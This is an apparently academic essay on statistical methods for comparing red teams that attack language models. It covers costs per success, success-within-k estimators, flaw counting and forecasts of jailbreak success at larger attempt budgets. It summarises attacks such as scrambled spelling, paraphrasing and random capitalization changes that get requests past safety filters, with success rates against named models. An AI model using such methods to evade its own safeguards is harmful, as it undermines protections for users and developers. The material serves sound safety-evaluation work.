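Even when every attempt uses a different input, some attempts may be more likely to succeed than others. Zhang and colleagues compared scrambled spelling with paraphrasing, using about 100 different texts per request for each method. The filters they tested were vulnerable to different kinds of change. Against one filter, at least one scrambled text got through for 93 of 100 requests, and at least one paraphrase did for 67. Against another, the figures were 53 for scrambling and 86 for paraphrasing.

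Repeating an input can also give a red team a new chance against one part of a system but not another. With the classifier from the SAGE comparison, ten of the 100 disguised requests got through on every try and 86 never did, so repeating a request could bring a new answer from the model but hardly ever a new verdict from the classifier. A report should therefore give the number of distinct inputs as well as the number of attempts.

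### Converting between hours, tokens and dollars

*Render Before Reading* also reports the cost of a human test. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues recruited seven experts through a specialist company. The experts worked for 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000, or roughly $139 an hour. They submitted 2,894 attack strategies, of which 386 succeeded. They averaged about 20 strategies an hour, at a cost of about $7 per strategy and $52 per successful one.

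The experts' success rate was 13.3% per strategy, close to the contest's 12.8% per submission, but the two figures measure different things. A strategy counted as successful if it worked against at least one of four models, as either text or an image, so it had up to eight chances. A contest submission had to work against one particular model.

Costs are even harder to compare because the contest's $40,000 prize pool leaves out the participants' unpaid time, the organizers' work and the cost of running the models. The prize pool comes to $4.63 per success, about one-eleventh of the experts' cost. If each chat took two minutes, the participants spent about 9,050 hours. That time would cost $1.26 million, or $145 per success, at the experts' rate, and about $21 per success at $20 an hour. A sponsor may care only about its own spending, but that doesn't measure the effort behind the results.

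The experts' results also show why automated and human budgets are hard to compare within a single paper. The test used 42 cases in which an agent handled banking tasks. With attacks delivered as text, the experts' strategies broke Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97.6% of the cases, GPT-5.4 mini on 47.6%, GPT-5.5 on 19.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 14.3%. Adding the attacks from two automated attackers raised the figure for GPT-5.4 mini to 83.3% and left the other three unchanged. (The paper gives the combined results out of 45 cases, but 83.3% is a whole number of cases out of 42 and not out of 45.)

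The automated attackers optimized their attacks against Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 and Opus faced only attacks developed for other models, so the results don't show that the automated attackers were useful against only one model. The human and automated budgets were also in different units. One of the automated attackers trained a small model to write short additions to an attack, using 200 trial runs for each combination of model, task and goal. If it did this for all 45 banking cases, four models and both forms of input, it made 72,000 runs, about 25 times the number of human strategies. Deciding which side was better value would require a price for those runs.

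Providers usually charge for model use by the token, a word or piece of a word, but tokens do not convert to dollars at a fixed rate. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues measured the cost of ordinary tasks, without attacks. On a benchmark of software repairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 2.02 million tokens per attempt and cost 35 cents. GPT-5.4 mini used about half as many tokens, 1.08 million, but cost 61 cents. The type of task affected the cost per attempt even more. On a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 mini used 95,000 tokens and cost about 4 cents per conversation, so one software repair attempt cost as much as 14 conversations.

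Computation is a better scale than dollars for comparing two algorithms, because it doesn't change when a provider cuts its prices. But outsiders often cannot measure the computation behind a commercial model, and there is no useful way to measure human thought as computation. Counting queries is easier, but a call to a small model that writes 30 tokens then counts the same as a call to a large model that reads a long conversation.

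Elapsed time also depends on how many people work in parallel. The experts' 144 hours came to about 21 hours each, so seven people working at once could finish in three working days. One person would need 18, at the same labor cost. Automated attackers can often shorten the wait further by running many copies at once, though this doesn't reduce the number of queries.

### Fixed and marginal cost

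A team pays a fixed cost once, for example to develop an attacking program, and a marginal cost for each additional test. Zhou and colleagues separate the two for several automated attackers, counting all the model calls needed to create and refine an attack. The table below shows their results against Llama-3.1-70B on 240 harmful prompts. The last column spreads the development calls over those prompts.

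| Attacker | Success rate | Calls per prompt | Development calls | Average calls per prompt, with development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 26 | None listed | 26 |
| TAP | 60% | 762 | None listed | 762 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% | 4 | 6,000 | 29 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 8 | 60,000 | 258 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 14 | 82 | 14 |

AutoDAN-Turbo uses about a third as many calls per prompt as PAIR, but about ten times as many once its 60,000 development calls are included. Which method uses fewer calls in total depends on the number of prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo saves 18 calls per prompt compared with PAIR, so it needs more than 3,333 prompts to make up for its development calls. Compared with TAP, it saves 754 calls per prompt and makes up for them after 80 prompts.

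AutoRedTeamer has the lowest average number of calls and the highest success rate in the table, although its development figure excludes the borrowed attacks. The paper's claim that it reduces computational costs by 46% matches the drop from PAIR's 26 calls to AutoRedTeamer's 14. The 46% is therefore a saving in calls, and the saving in computation or money may be different.

The same problem affects comparisons between people and programs. Suppose a human team and an automated team each break 30 of 40 scenarios on a new system. Labor costs $140 an hour and each query to the target costs 5 cents. The automated team also spent $22,000 developing its program.

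| Measure | Human team | Automated team |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per test | 1,500 | 40,000 |
| Labor per test | 100 hours | 10 hours |
| Elapsed time per test | 4 days | 8 hours |
| Marginal cost per test | $14,075 | $3,400 |
| Total cost of one test | $14,075 | $25,400 |
| Total cost of two tests | $28,150 | $28,800 |
| Total cost of three tests | $42,225 | $32,200 |

The human team does better when measured by queries, and the automated team does better when measured by labor per test or elapsed time. The human team's total cost is much lower for one test and slightly lower for two, but the automated team's is lower from the third test onward. A developer who tests one system a year might choose differently from one who tests every new version of a model.

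The result also depends on the price of a query. At 61 cents, the cost of one software-repair attempt with GPT-5.4 mini, each test would cost the automated team $25,800 and the human team $14,915, so the automated team would never recover its development cost. With these numbers, the automated team is cheaper per test only if a query costs less than about 33 cents.

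## Estimating what each team would find with the same budget

Suppose a crowd attacks one scenario 400 times and succeeds eight times, while a team of experts attacks it 20 times and succeeds once. Both teams broke the scenario, so they tie on the max metric. The experts have the higher mean, 5% against 2%. To compare the teams at equal budgets, an analyst also needs to estimate the chance that the crowd would have broken the scenario with only 20 attempts.

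If the attempts are independent, the analyst can use the crowd's log to estimate how likely the crowd would be to find a success in 20 attempts. The estimate is the fraction of random 20-attempt samples from the 400 that include at least one success. A short formula gives this fraction exactly, so the analyst doesn't need to draw any samples.

### Success within k attempts

Let n be the number of attempts a team made on a scenario, c the number that succeeded, and k the smaller budget. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures. The share that contains at least one success is therefore:

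success within k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The formula comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 programming problems to measure how often at least one of k programs would work. Earlier researchers had generated k programs per problem and checked whether any passed, which gives a noisy estimate because it depends on a single batch. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and used the formula to average over every possible batch of up to 100.

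For the crowd, C(400, 20) is a 34-digit number, so it is easier to work with the 380 attempts left out. If the 20 chosen attempts contain no success, all eight successes must be among those 380. The probability of that is 380/400 × 379/399 × … × 373/393 (eight fractions), or 0.661. The crowd's estimated probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is therefore about 34%.

When a test has several scenarios, the analyst should apply the formula to each one and average the results. Suppose the crowd had split its 400 attempts equally between two scenarios, and all eight successes came on the first. The formula gives 58% for the first scenario and 0% for the second, an average of 29%. Pooling the attempts would give 34% again, because it treats the successes as if they were spread across both scenarios.

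In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues use the same formula alongside the average number of attempts needed for the first success. If the attempts are in random order, this average is (n + 1)/(c + 1), which is about 45 for the crowd and 10.5 for the experts.

### Why the experts' 100% says little

The formula gives 100% for the experts. They made exactly 20 attempts, so the only way to choose 20 is to take them all, including the one that succeeded. If that attempt had failed, the formula would have given 0%. When k equals n, the formula can only give 0% or 100% on a single scenario.

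The experts' true success rate is very uncertain. They succeeded once in 20 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for their per-attempt rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. That puts their chance of at least one success in 20 attempts between 2.5% and 99.7%. The crowd's interval for the same chance is much narrower, about 16% to 55%, because it made 20 times as many attempts.

The experts' one success is weak evidence that they are better than the crowd. The two teams had nine successes in 420 attempts. If those nine fell at random among the 420, the experts' 20 attempts would include at least one success 36% of the time.

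Choosing a smaller k makes the experts' score look less extreme. At k = 10 they score 50% and the crowd 18%, but the 50% is still based on one success. Adding scenarios works better. Across 40 scenarios, the experts' scores of 0% and 100% average to the share of scenarios they broke, which can be useful.

For large n, Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give the approximate variance of the estimate on one scenario, where p is the true per-attempt rate:

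variance ≈ k² p (1 − p)^(2k − 1) / n

At p = 2%, k = 20 and n = 400, this gives a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. Halving it would take four times as many attempts.

### Why k cannot exceed n

The formula can't estimate what the experts would have achieved with 400 attempts, though that might seem fairer than adjusting the crowd's result, because there is no way to choose 400 attempts from 20.

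Without further assumptions, no formula based on n yes-or-no results can give an unbiased estimate of 1 − (1 − p)^k when k is greater than n. An unbiased estimate is one that is right on average, whatever the true value of p. Walder and Karkhanis prove that none exists in this case using a 1950 theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov. The average of any estimate based on n such results is a polynomial in p of degree n or less, but 1 − (1 − p)^k is a polynomial of degree k. The two can match for every p only if k is no greater than n.

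A team that fails 20 times in a row might be facing a scenario it can never break, or one it breaks on 1% of attempts. In the second case, it would still fail 20 times in a row 82% of the time. With 400 attempts, its chance of at least one success would be 0% in the first case and 98% in the second. To choose between them, an analyst needs a model of how success rates vary. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a model to predict results at untested budgets. Estimating what the larger team would find with the smaller team's budget avoids that extra assumption.

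### The best score among k attempts

When the judge grades severity, the analyst can estimate the expected best score among k attempts. The reasoning is the same, but the formula averages the highest score in each possible group of k instead of counting the groups with a success. If the n scores are in order from lowest to highest, and s(i) is the i-th lowest, then:

expected best of k = sum over i from k to n of [C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)] × s(i)

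The weight on each score is the share of groups in which it is the highest. For s(i) to be the highest, the other k − 1 members must come from the i − 1 scores below it, and there are C(i − 1, k − 1) ways to choose them.

If a team's five attempts score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, they form ten possible pairs. The higher score is 10 in four pairs, 4 in three, 3 in two and 2 in one. The expected best of two attempts is therefore (4 × 10 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 2)/10 = 6.

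The formula gives the mean score, 4, when k = 1 and the maximum, 10, when k = 5. The mean and max metrics are therefore the two ends of one curve, and to compare teams with equal budgets, we evaluate both teams' curves at the same k.

This method treats the steps on the severity scale as equal, so one score of 10 counts as much as five scores of 2. If a judge's scores are not suited to this arithmetic, the analyst can set a threshold, such as 8 out of 10, and use the yes-or-no formula for attempts that reach it.

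### A shortcut that favors the larger team

A simpler way to estimate success within k attempts is to put the observed rate c/n into the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. This gives 33% for the crowd, very close to the 34% above, and 64% for the experts, which looks more sensible than 100%.

The shortcut is equivalent to drawing attempts with replacement, so the same attempt can appear several times in a group of k. Repeats leave fewer distinct attempts in the group, which makes the estimate too low on average. Chen and colleagues found that the estimate is still somewhat low even when n is more than five times k, and that a model's results can look better just because it had more samples.

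This is a serious problem when teams differ in size. Suppose both teams succeed on 5% of attempts, so each has a true 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The shortcut gives an average estimate of 63% for a crowd that made 400 attempts and 48% for experts who made 20. The crowd therefore appears to lead by 15 points, even though the teams are equally skilled.

The same choice arises with graded scores. For the five scores above, the two methods give:

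| Budget k | Expected best, without replacement | Expected best, with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 7.9 |

At the full budget of five, drawing with replacement gives 7.9, although the team really did score a 10.

Machine-learning researchers have argued over which method to use. They often train a model many times with different settings and report only the best version, so whoever does more training runs has an advantage. *Show Your Work* (2019) proposed reporting the expected best result for each number of runs and estimated it with replacement. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average and derived the version without replacement. In one of its simulations, with 25 runs per model, the bias was large enough to put the wrong model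 ahead at budgets of 20 to 25 runs.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the original estimate was biased, but defended it because the unbiased estimate varies more from one sample to the next and so can be further from the truth in any particular case. They trained two text classifiers 100 times each, then repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of the results for each classifier and compared the estimated best results for a budget equal to the number drawn. The worse classifier came out ahead more often with the unbiased estimate than with the biased ones.

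The experts' 100% illustrates the instability that Dodge and colleagues describe. But their test gave both classifiers the same number of runs. When one team has 20 times as many attempts as the other, the bias falls mainly on the smaller team, and collecting more data from the crowd makes the bias more uneven. For teams of unequal size, it is better to use the unbiased estimate and show its uncertainty.

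### Counting distinct flaws at the same budget

Ecologists have long had to compare collections of different sizes. A larger collection of insects will usually contain more species, even if it comes from a forest with no more species than the other. To compare the two fairly, ecologists use rarefaction, which estimates how many species the larger collection would have contained if it had been as small as the other.

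In 1971 the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert, in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, gave an exact formula for this. The biologist Howard Sanders had proposed a method three years earlier, but Hurlbert found that it usually overestimated the number of species, by 12% to 53% in four of his five test cases. If a collection has N individuals, of which N(i) belong to species i, the expected number of species among k individuals is:

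expected species = sum over species of [1 − C(N − N(i), k) / C(N, k)]

Each term is the success-within-k formula, where success means catching species i. Hurlbert's example compares a collection of 1,013 individuals and 70 species with one of 780 individuals and 65 species. The ecologist calculates the expected number of species in a random sample of 780 individuals from the larger collection, then compares that number with 65.

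For a red team, each attempt is an individual and each distinct flaw is a species. Suppose a crowd makes 400 attempts and finds six flaws. It hits one flaw 20 times, another six times and the other four once each. Experts make 40 attempts, succeed five times and find three flaws. With 40 attempts, the crowd would have an 88% chance of finding its most common flaw, a 47% chance of finding the next and a 10% chance of finding each of the other four. On average, it would find about 1.8 flaws, compared with the experts' three.

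Dividing the crowd's six flaws by ten, because it made ten times as many attempts, gives 0.6. This underestimates what the crowd would find with the same budget, since most of its later successes repeated flaws it would probably have found early on.

The analyst can also compare the teams at an equal number of successes instead of an equal number of attempts. A random five of the crowd's 30 successes would cover about 2.4 different flaws on average, while the experts' five covered three. The teams are closer on this measure, so much of the experts' lead at 40 attempts comes from succeeding more often rather than finding more varied flaws.

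A ranking at one budget may not hold at another. Hurlbert warns that the curves for two collections can cross, and quotes the statistician Udny Yule, who had the same problem comparing authors' vocabularies. For example, a team that knows three flaws well will find them quickly and then stop improving, while a crowd that can find 20 rare flaws will start more slowly and overtake it. Hurlbert also says the comparison is most reliable when each collection is a complete count of equal areas or a random sample. A red team's attempts are neither, so the result describes these attackers and their methods rather than everything that could go wrong with the system.

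### Estimating what remains unseen

The flaws that a team has found only once are a guide to how many it has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during work on the Enigma codes in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new flaw:

chance of a new flaw ≈ (number of flaws found exactly once) / (number of attempts)

This is because each attempt can be taken out of the log and compared with the rest to see whether it found a flaw that no other attempt found. The share of attempts that did is the number of flaws found once, divided by n. The next attempt should have roughly the same chance of finding something new.

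*STADS* tests this on a fuzzer and counts each path through the tested software as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had taken 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new path was about seven in a million per input. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, the number of such paths had fallen to 95 and the chance to about eight in ten million. Estimates based on the time since the last discovery were much less reliable and sometimes changed ten-thousandfold within seconds.

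In the red-team example, the crowd found four flaws exactly once each in 400 attempts, so its next attempt has about a 1% chance of revealing a new one. If the experts found two flaws exactly once each in their 40 attempts, their chance is 5%. But the crowd has searched for longer and already found the easier flaws. After 40 attempts, its chance would have been about 2.5%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the experts' 5%.

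A related estimate, Chao1, gives a lower bound on the total number of flaws. If f₁ flaws were found once and f₂ were found twice, Chao1 adds about f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found. When f₂ is zero, as it is for the crowd, it adds about f₁(f₁ − 1)/2. The crowd has probably missed at least six flaws beyond the six it found.

These estimates assume that the chance of hitting each flaw stays roughly the same throughout the search. The fuzzer broke this assumption by reusing inputs that had reached new paths, and red teams similarly build on what works. The *STADS* figures after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,370 paths, but the estimate after a week was only 5,408, so the earlier figure, which was meant to be a lower bound, was probably too high. The estimates also cover only what the team could find with its present methods, so a low chance of finding a new flaw may mean that few flaws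 remain or that the team has run out of ideas.

### When attempts build on each other

All these formulas treat attempts as interchangeable, but people and programs learn as they go. Suppose an automated attacker makes 400 queries in one run. Its first 199 queries fail, it finds a working method on the 200th, and by the end it has succeeded 100 times. The formula gives a 99.7% chance that 20 of these queries, chosen at random, would include a success. But if the run had stopped after 20 queries, it would have found nothing.

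Each query the program makes depends on the results of earlier queries in the run, so a late query can't be treated as if it could have been made first. Success within k queries can instead be estimated by running the program from scratch many times, keeping each run in its original order, and taking the share of runs that succeed in their first k queries. If one run in ten succeeds within 20 queries, the estimate for k = 20 is 10%, whatever happens later in the runs.

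The chance of breaking a scenario also depends on how successes are distributed among people. Suppose the crowd in the first example consisted of 20 people who made 20 attempts each, and the expert team was one person. If one member of the crowd found a method that worked and used it eight times, a randomly chosen member has a 5% chance of breaking the scenario with 20 attempts. If eight members succeeded once each, the chance is 40%. The formula for individual attempts gives 34% in both cases because it doesn't account for who made each successful attempt.

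An analyst comparing the crowd with one expert should therefore draw one person at a time, along with all of that person's attempts. For a comparison with a team of three experts, the analyst should draw three people at a time. If participants made different numbers of attempts, the analyst can draw people in random order, add each person's attempts in the order they were made, and stop when the budget runs out.

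If participants shared their successes during the contest, their results are not independent, even when each participant is treated as a single unit. The contest is then more like one long run, and only its first k attempts show what the crowd could find with a budget of k.

### How much information a crowd's attempts carry

Attempts by the same person tend to have similar results, so they tell an analyst less than the same number of attempts by different people. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If each person makes m attempts, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts by the same person, then:

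design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would measure the average success rate equally well. Suppose ten people make 50 attempts each and ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so their 500 attempts carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. If the success rate is 5%, the margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if all 500 attempts were independent.

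More attempts by the same people soon add little information. With ρ = 0.1, ten people can never provide more information than 100 independent attempts, however many attempts they make. If 50 people made ten attempts each, their 500 attempts would provide about as much information as 263 independent ones.

The loss is greater when some people make many more attempts than others. The m in the formula then becomes the sum of the squares of each person's number of attempts, divided by the total number of attempts. In the prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, participants averaged 585 chats each, but the 50 most active people held about 88% of the chats, which makes m at least 4,200. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the contest's 271,588 chats would provide no more information about the average success rate than about 6,300 independent chats.

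In practice, ρ is hard to measure, especially with only a few people. Resampling avoids the need to estimate it.

### Putting an interval on the difference

The bootstrap is a way to measure uncertainty by resampling the data. The analyst draws a new data set at random from the original, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result depends on who and what happened to be in the test. For two teams that attacked the same scenarios, the procedure is:

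1. Draw scenarios with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, and use the same draw for both teams.
2. Draw people with replacement from each team, as many as the team had, and keep all of each person's attempts on the chosen scenarios. For an automated attacker, draw whole runs.
3. Calculate success within k for each team on each scenario, average over the scenarios and subtract one team's average from the other's.
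4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

Resampling people accounts for the chance that another crowd would have had different skills, and resampling scenarios does the same for the choice of targets. Resampling individual attempts instead usually makes the interval too narrow, because it treats each person's attempts as if they came from different people.

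The analyst should compare the teams scenario by scenario, because some scenarios are much easier than others. Suppose that, with equal budgets on 40 scenarios, the experts break 20 and the crowd breaks 16. Both teams break the same 15, the experts break five more and the crowd breaks one more. The experts lead by ten percentage points. The standard error of that lead is about 11 points if the analyst ignores the pairing, but about six with a paired comparison, because the 15 scenarios that both teams broke and the 19 that neither broke no longer add noise. The lead is still too small to rule out chance, but a paired test needs far fewer extra scenarios than an unpaired one to determine whether the teams differ.

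Teams rarely make the same number of attempts on every scenario. If the experts made 20 attempts on one scenario and five on another, the analyst can set k to 20 for the first and five for the second, provided the crowd made at least that many. The analyst should leave out scenarios that only one team attacked, or the comparison will partly measure which team had the easier targets.

The bootstrap works badly when k is close to n. If a team succeeded once in 100 attempts, a resample of 100 will miss the success 37% of the time, so the resampled results tend to be too low. *Depth, Not Breadth* shows this effect. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues broke 67 of 100 requests with 100 attempts each. When they resampled both requests and attempts, they got an interval of 51 to 70, with the observed result near the top. They describe the lower limit as conservative.

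Best scores have a similar problem, since a resample cannot contain a score higher than the best one observed. Tang and colleagues took samples of 50 results and used the bootstrap to calculate 95% intervals for the expected best score out of 20. Only about 70% of those intervals contained the true value.

For an automated attacker that starts afresh on each scenario, the analyst can avoid the first problem by resampling only the scenarios, not the attempts within them, because the differences between scenarios already include the luck of individual attempts. This doesn't work for people who attacked several scenarios, since one talented person can raise the results on all of them.

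Resampling works less well for a very small team. With only three experts, one resample in nine will consist of the same person three times, and no amount of resampling can show what a fourth expert would have done. Publishing each expert's results separately is more informative in that case.

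## Reading and extending success curves

A success curve shows a team's success within k attempts for every budget k, up to the number of attempts made. For each k, the analyst calculates success within k on every scenario, averages over the scenarios and plots the average against k. For an attacker that learns as it goes, the curve shows the share of fresh runs that succeed within their first k queries. The budget axis is usually logarithmic, so the first ten attempts are still readable on a curve that runs to thousands.

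Reading up from a fixed budget on the curve gives the share of scenarios the team breaks with that budget, and reading across from a fixed share gives the budget the team needs to reach it. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack that makes small random changes to a harmful request, such as altering its capitalization, until one version succeeds. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 41% of 159 requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Breaking 74% of the requests took 6,000 attempts with this attack alone and 274 when a second technique was added. The paper calls this a 28-fold improvement, but 6,000 divided by 274 is about 22.

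The second reading matters most near the top of the curve. Two attackers that break 95% and 97% of scenarios look almost equal, but the first may need several times as many attempts to reach 97%.

### Why the average rate does not fix the curve

Two sets of scenarios with the same average per-attempt success rate can have very different curves. If every scenario has a 10% chance of breaking on each attempt, ten attempts at each will break about 65% of them. If one scenario in ten always breaks and the rest never do, the average rate is still 10%, but the share broken stays at 10% however many attempts are made.

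If the average success rate per attempt is m and attempts on each scenario are independent, the success rate within k attempts must lie between m and 1 − (1 − m)^k. Differences between scenarios lower the curve because more of the successes fall on scenarios that the attacker has already broken. For example, if half the scenarios have p = 19% and the other half have p = 1%, the average is 10%, and ten attempts break 49% of scenarios.

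To reconstruct a success curve, an analyst needs the number of attempts and successes on each scenario, not just a published average. These counts are enough if the attempts are interchangeable, but if the attacker adapts, the analyst also needs the results in order.

### Curves that cross

Feng and colleagues compared two attackers on the same 159 requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the target. One was ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write additions to a request that make a target more likely to comply. The other made random changes to the request, as in the earlier work by Hughes and colleagues.

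With one attempt per request, ADV-LLM broke more requests than the random changes did. By 15 attempts, the random changes had overtaken it, and at 1,000 attempts they had broken 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM. The ranking of the two attackers therefore depends on how many attempts each gets per request.

Both rankings are valid. ADV-LLM is the greater threat to a service that blocks users after a few refusals, while the random changes are more dangerous where attackers can automate their attempts. An organizer who wants a single winner should choose the budget before seeing the curves, because choosing it afterward would let them pick the winner.

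### A model of uneven difficulty

Feng and colleagues explain the crossing with a model of how success rates vary between scenarios. Each scenario has its own per-attempt success rate, θ, which stays the same from one attempt to the next. Across scenarios, θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is proportional to

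θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

and its average is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many scenarios have success rates close to zero. When β is below 1, many have rates close to 100%.

A scenario with success rate θ survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Multiplying this by the density adds N to the exponent of (1 − θ), so the result has the same form as before, with β + N in place of β. Integrating over θ gives the average share of scenarios still unbroken:

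unbroken share after N attempts = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the second fraction is close to N^(−α), so

unbroken share after N attempts ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

The N^(−α) arises because the scenarios that survive N attempts are mostly those with success rates below about 1/N. Near zero, the density of success rates θ is proportional to θ^(α − 1), so the share of scenarios with rates below 1/N is proportional to N^(−α).

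When success rates are uniformly distributed across scenarios (α = β = 1), the exact formula gives an unbroken share of 1/(N + 1), or 10% after nine attempts. If every scenario instead had the mean success rate of 50%, only 0.2% would remain unbroken after nine attempts.

Success rates rise faster at large budgets when α is larger. One sentence in the paper mistakenly links a small α to rapidly growing risk, which contradicts both the paper's formula and the results for its two attackers whose curves cross. The table below uses the parameters Feng and colleagues fitted to those attackers, with success judged by the HarmBench classifier. The 1,000-attempt results are measured, and the other percentages are calculated from the fitted distributions.

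| | ADV-LLM | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| β | 0.44 | 2.14 |
| Requests with a success rate above 90% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Requests with a success rate below 0.1% | 26% | 11% |
| Broken within 1 attempt | 27% | 15% |
| Broken within 15 attempts | 52% | 56% |
| Broken within 1,000 attempts | 75.2% | 92.6% |

ADV-LLM almost always succeeds on some requests and almost never on many others, so it does well on the first attempt and gains little from further attempts. The random changes rarely have a high chance of success on any request, but they have a realistic chance on more requests.

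The model also explains why success curves flatten even when an attacker is as good as ever and hasn't run out of ideas. The attacker tends to succeed on the easy scenarios first, which leaves the hard ones. If a randomly chosen scenario has survived N attempts, the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + N). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, that is 9.1% for the first attempt and 0.4% after 100 failures.

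### Forecasting a larger budget

The Beta model supplies the assumption that an analyst needs to go beyond the tested budget. Suppose a team has made n attempts on every scenario and broken a share ASR@n, and the analyst wants to know the share it would break with N. The constant C appears in the formula for both budgets, so dividing one by the other removes it:

forecast ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

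Feng and colleagues call this the anchored forecast, because it starts from an observed point on the curve. If a team has broken 60% of scenarios with 100 attempts each, 40% remain unbroken. With α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the unbroken share by (1/10)^0.4, or 0.398, which leaves 16%. The forecast for 1,000 attempts per scenario is therefore 84%.

To estimate α, the analyst finds the values of α and β that make the observed success counts most likely. This is better than fitting a Beta distribution to the raw success rates, which would treat zero successes in 100 attempts as a true rate of zero, even though a scenario with a true rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of producing that result.

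The same formula, rearranged, gives the budget needed to reach a target share τ:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

A forecast of the number of attempts needed to break a high share of scenarios is much more sensitive to errors in α than a forecast of the share broken after a given number of attempts, so it deserves less trust. In the example, if α could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the forecast share broken after 1,000 attempts ranges only from 80% to 87%, but the number of attempts needed to break 95% of scenarios ranges from 102,400 down to 6,400.

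Feng and colleagues give a confidence interval for the anchored forecast that accounts for uncertainty in α but treats ASR@n as exact. That can be reasonable for a fixed list of scenarios. If the scenarios are meant to represent a wider population, ASR@n is uncertain too. With 159 scenarios, a 60% success rate has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

### How accurate the forecasts were

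To test their method, Feng and colleagues combined three attackers, two targets and two judges, making 12 cases. They collected 10,000 attempts on every request, which gave them the true result for 1,000 attempts. They then drew 100 attempts per request at random and used only those to forecast it. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple estimate that puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the 12 results average 1.66.)

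The simple estimate is easy to improve on because it gives no chance of success to a request for which all of the first 100 attempts failed, and almost certain success within 1,000 attempts to any request for which at least one succeeded. Its forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore close to the share of requests that had already succeeded within 100.

Some of the cases were also easy to forecast because the attacker broke nearly everything. In the six cases where the true result was below 93%, the average error was 2.5 points for the anchored forecast and 17.3 for the simple one. The anchored forecast's largest error was about six points, when it predicted 82.5% and the true result was 88.6%. Nine of its 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high, so a developer using it can expect it to understate the risk slightly.

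Forecasts of the required budget had a weaker test. In three cases, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to estimate how many attempts it would take to break 95% of the requests. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The predictions were reasonably close, but every true number was less than 2.5 times the number of attempts already made, so the results give little support to a prediction that a target will withstand 100,000 attempts.

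The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 cases, was marginal in one and failed in two. In those last three cases, unusually many requests had success rates close to 0% or 100%. The forecasts for the two failed cases were still fairly accurate, with errors of 0.5 and 2.3 points. Passing the test doesn't establish that a long-range forecast is reliable, because the forecast depends on how many scenarios have success rates well below 1 in 100, and 100 attempts per scenario can't distinguish those rates from one another.

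Adding scenarios helps more than adding many attempts on each one. In simulations with 10,000 total attempts, α was most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 scenarios. Real test sets often have far fewer scenarios. Reducing the 159 requests to 80 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and reducing them to 40 raised it to 2.9.

### Where power laws come from

Hughes and colleagues had already extended success curves in 2024, using a pattern in the data instead of a model of the scenarios. They found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts:

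−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

This relationship is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line was fitted to the first 1,000 attempts and extended to 10,000 for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points and were consistently too low for targets with high final success rates.

When the success rate is close to 100%, its negative logarithm is almost equal to the unbroken share, so this formula and the Beta model agree. They can differ a lot at lower rates. If an attacker has broken 20% of scenarios with 100 attempts and both formulas use an exponent of 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 53% with the power law and 68% with the anchored formula. An analyst should therefore report which formula produced a forecast as well as the exponent.

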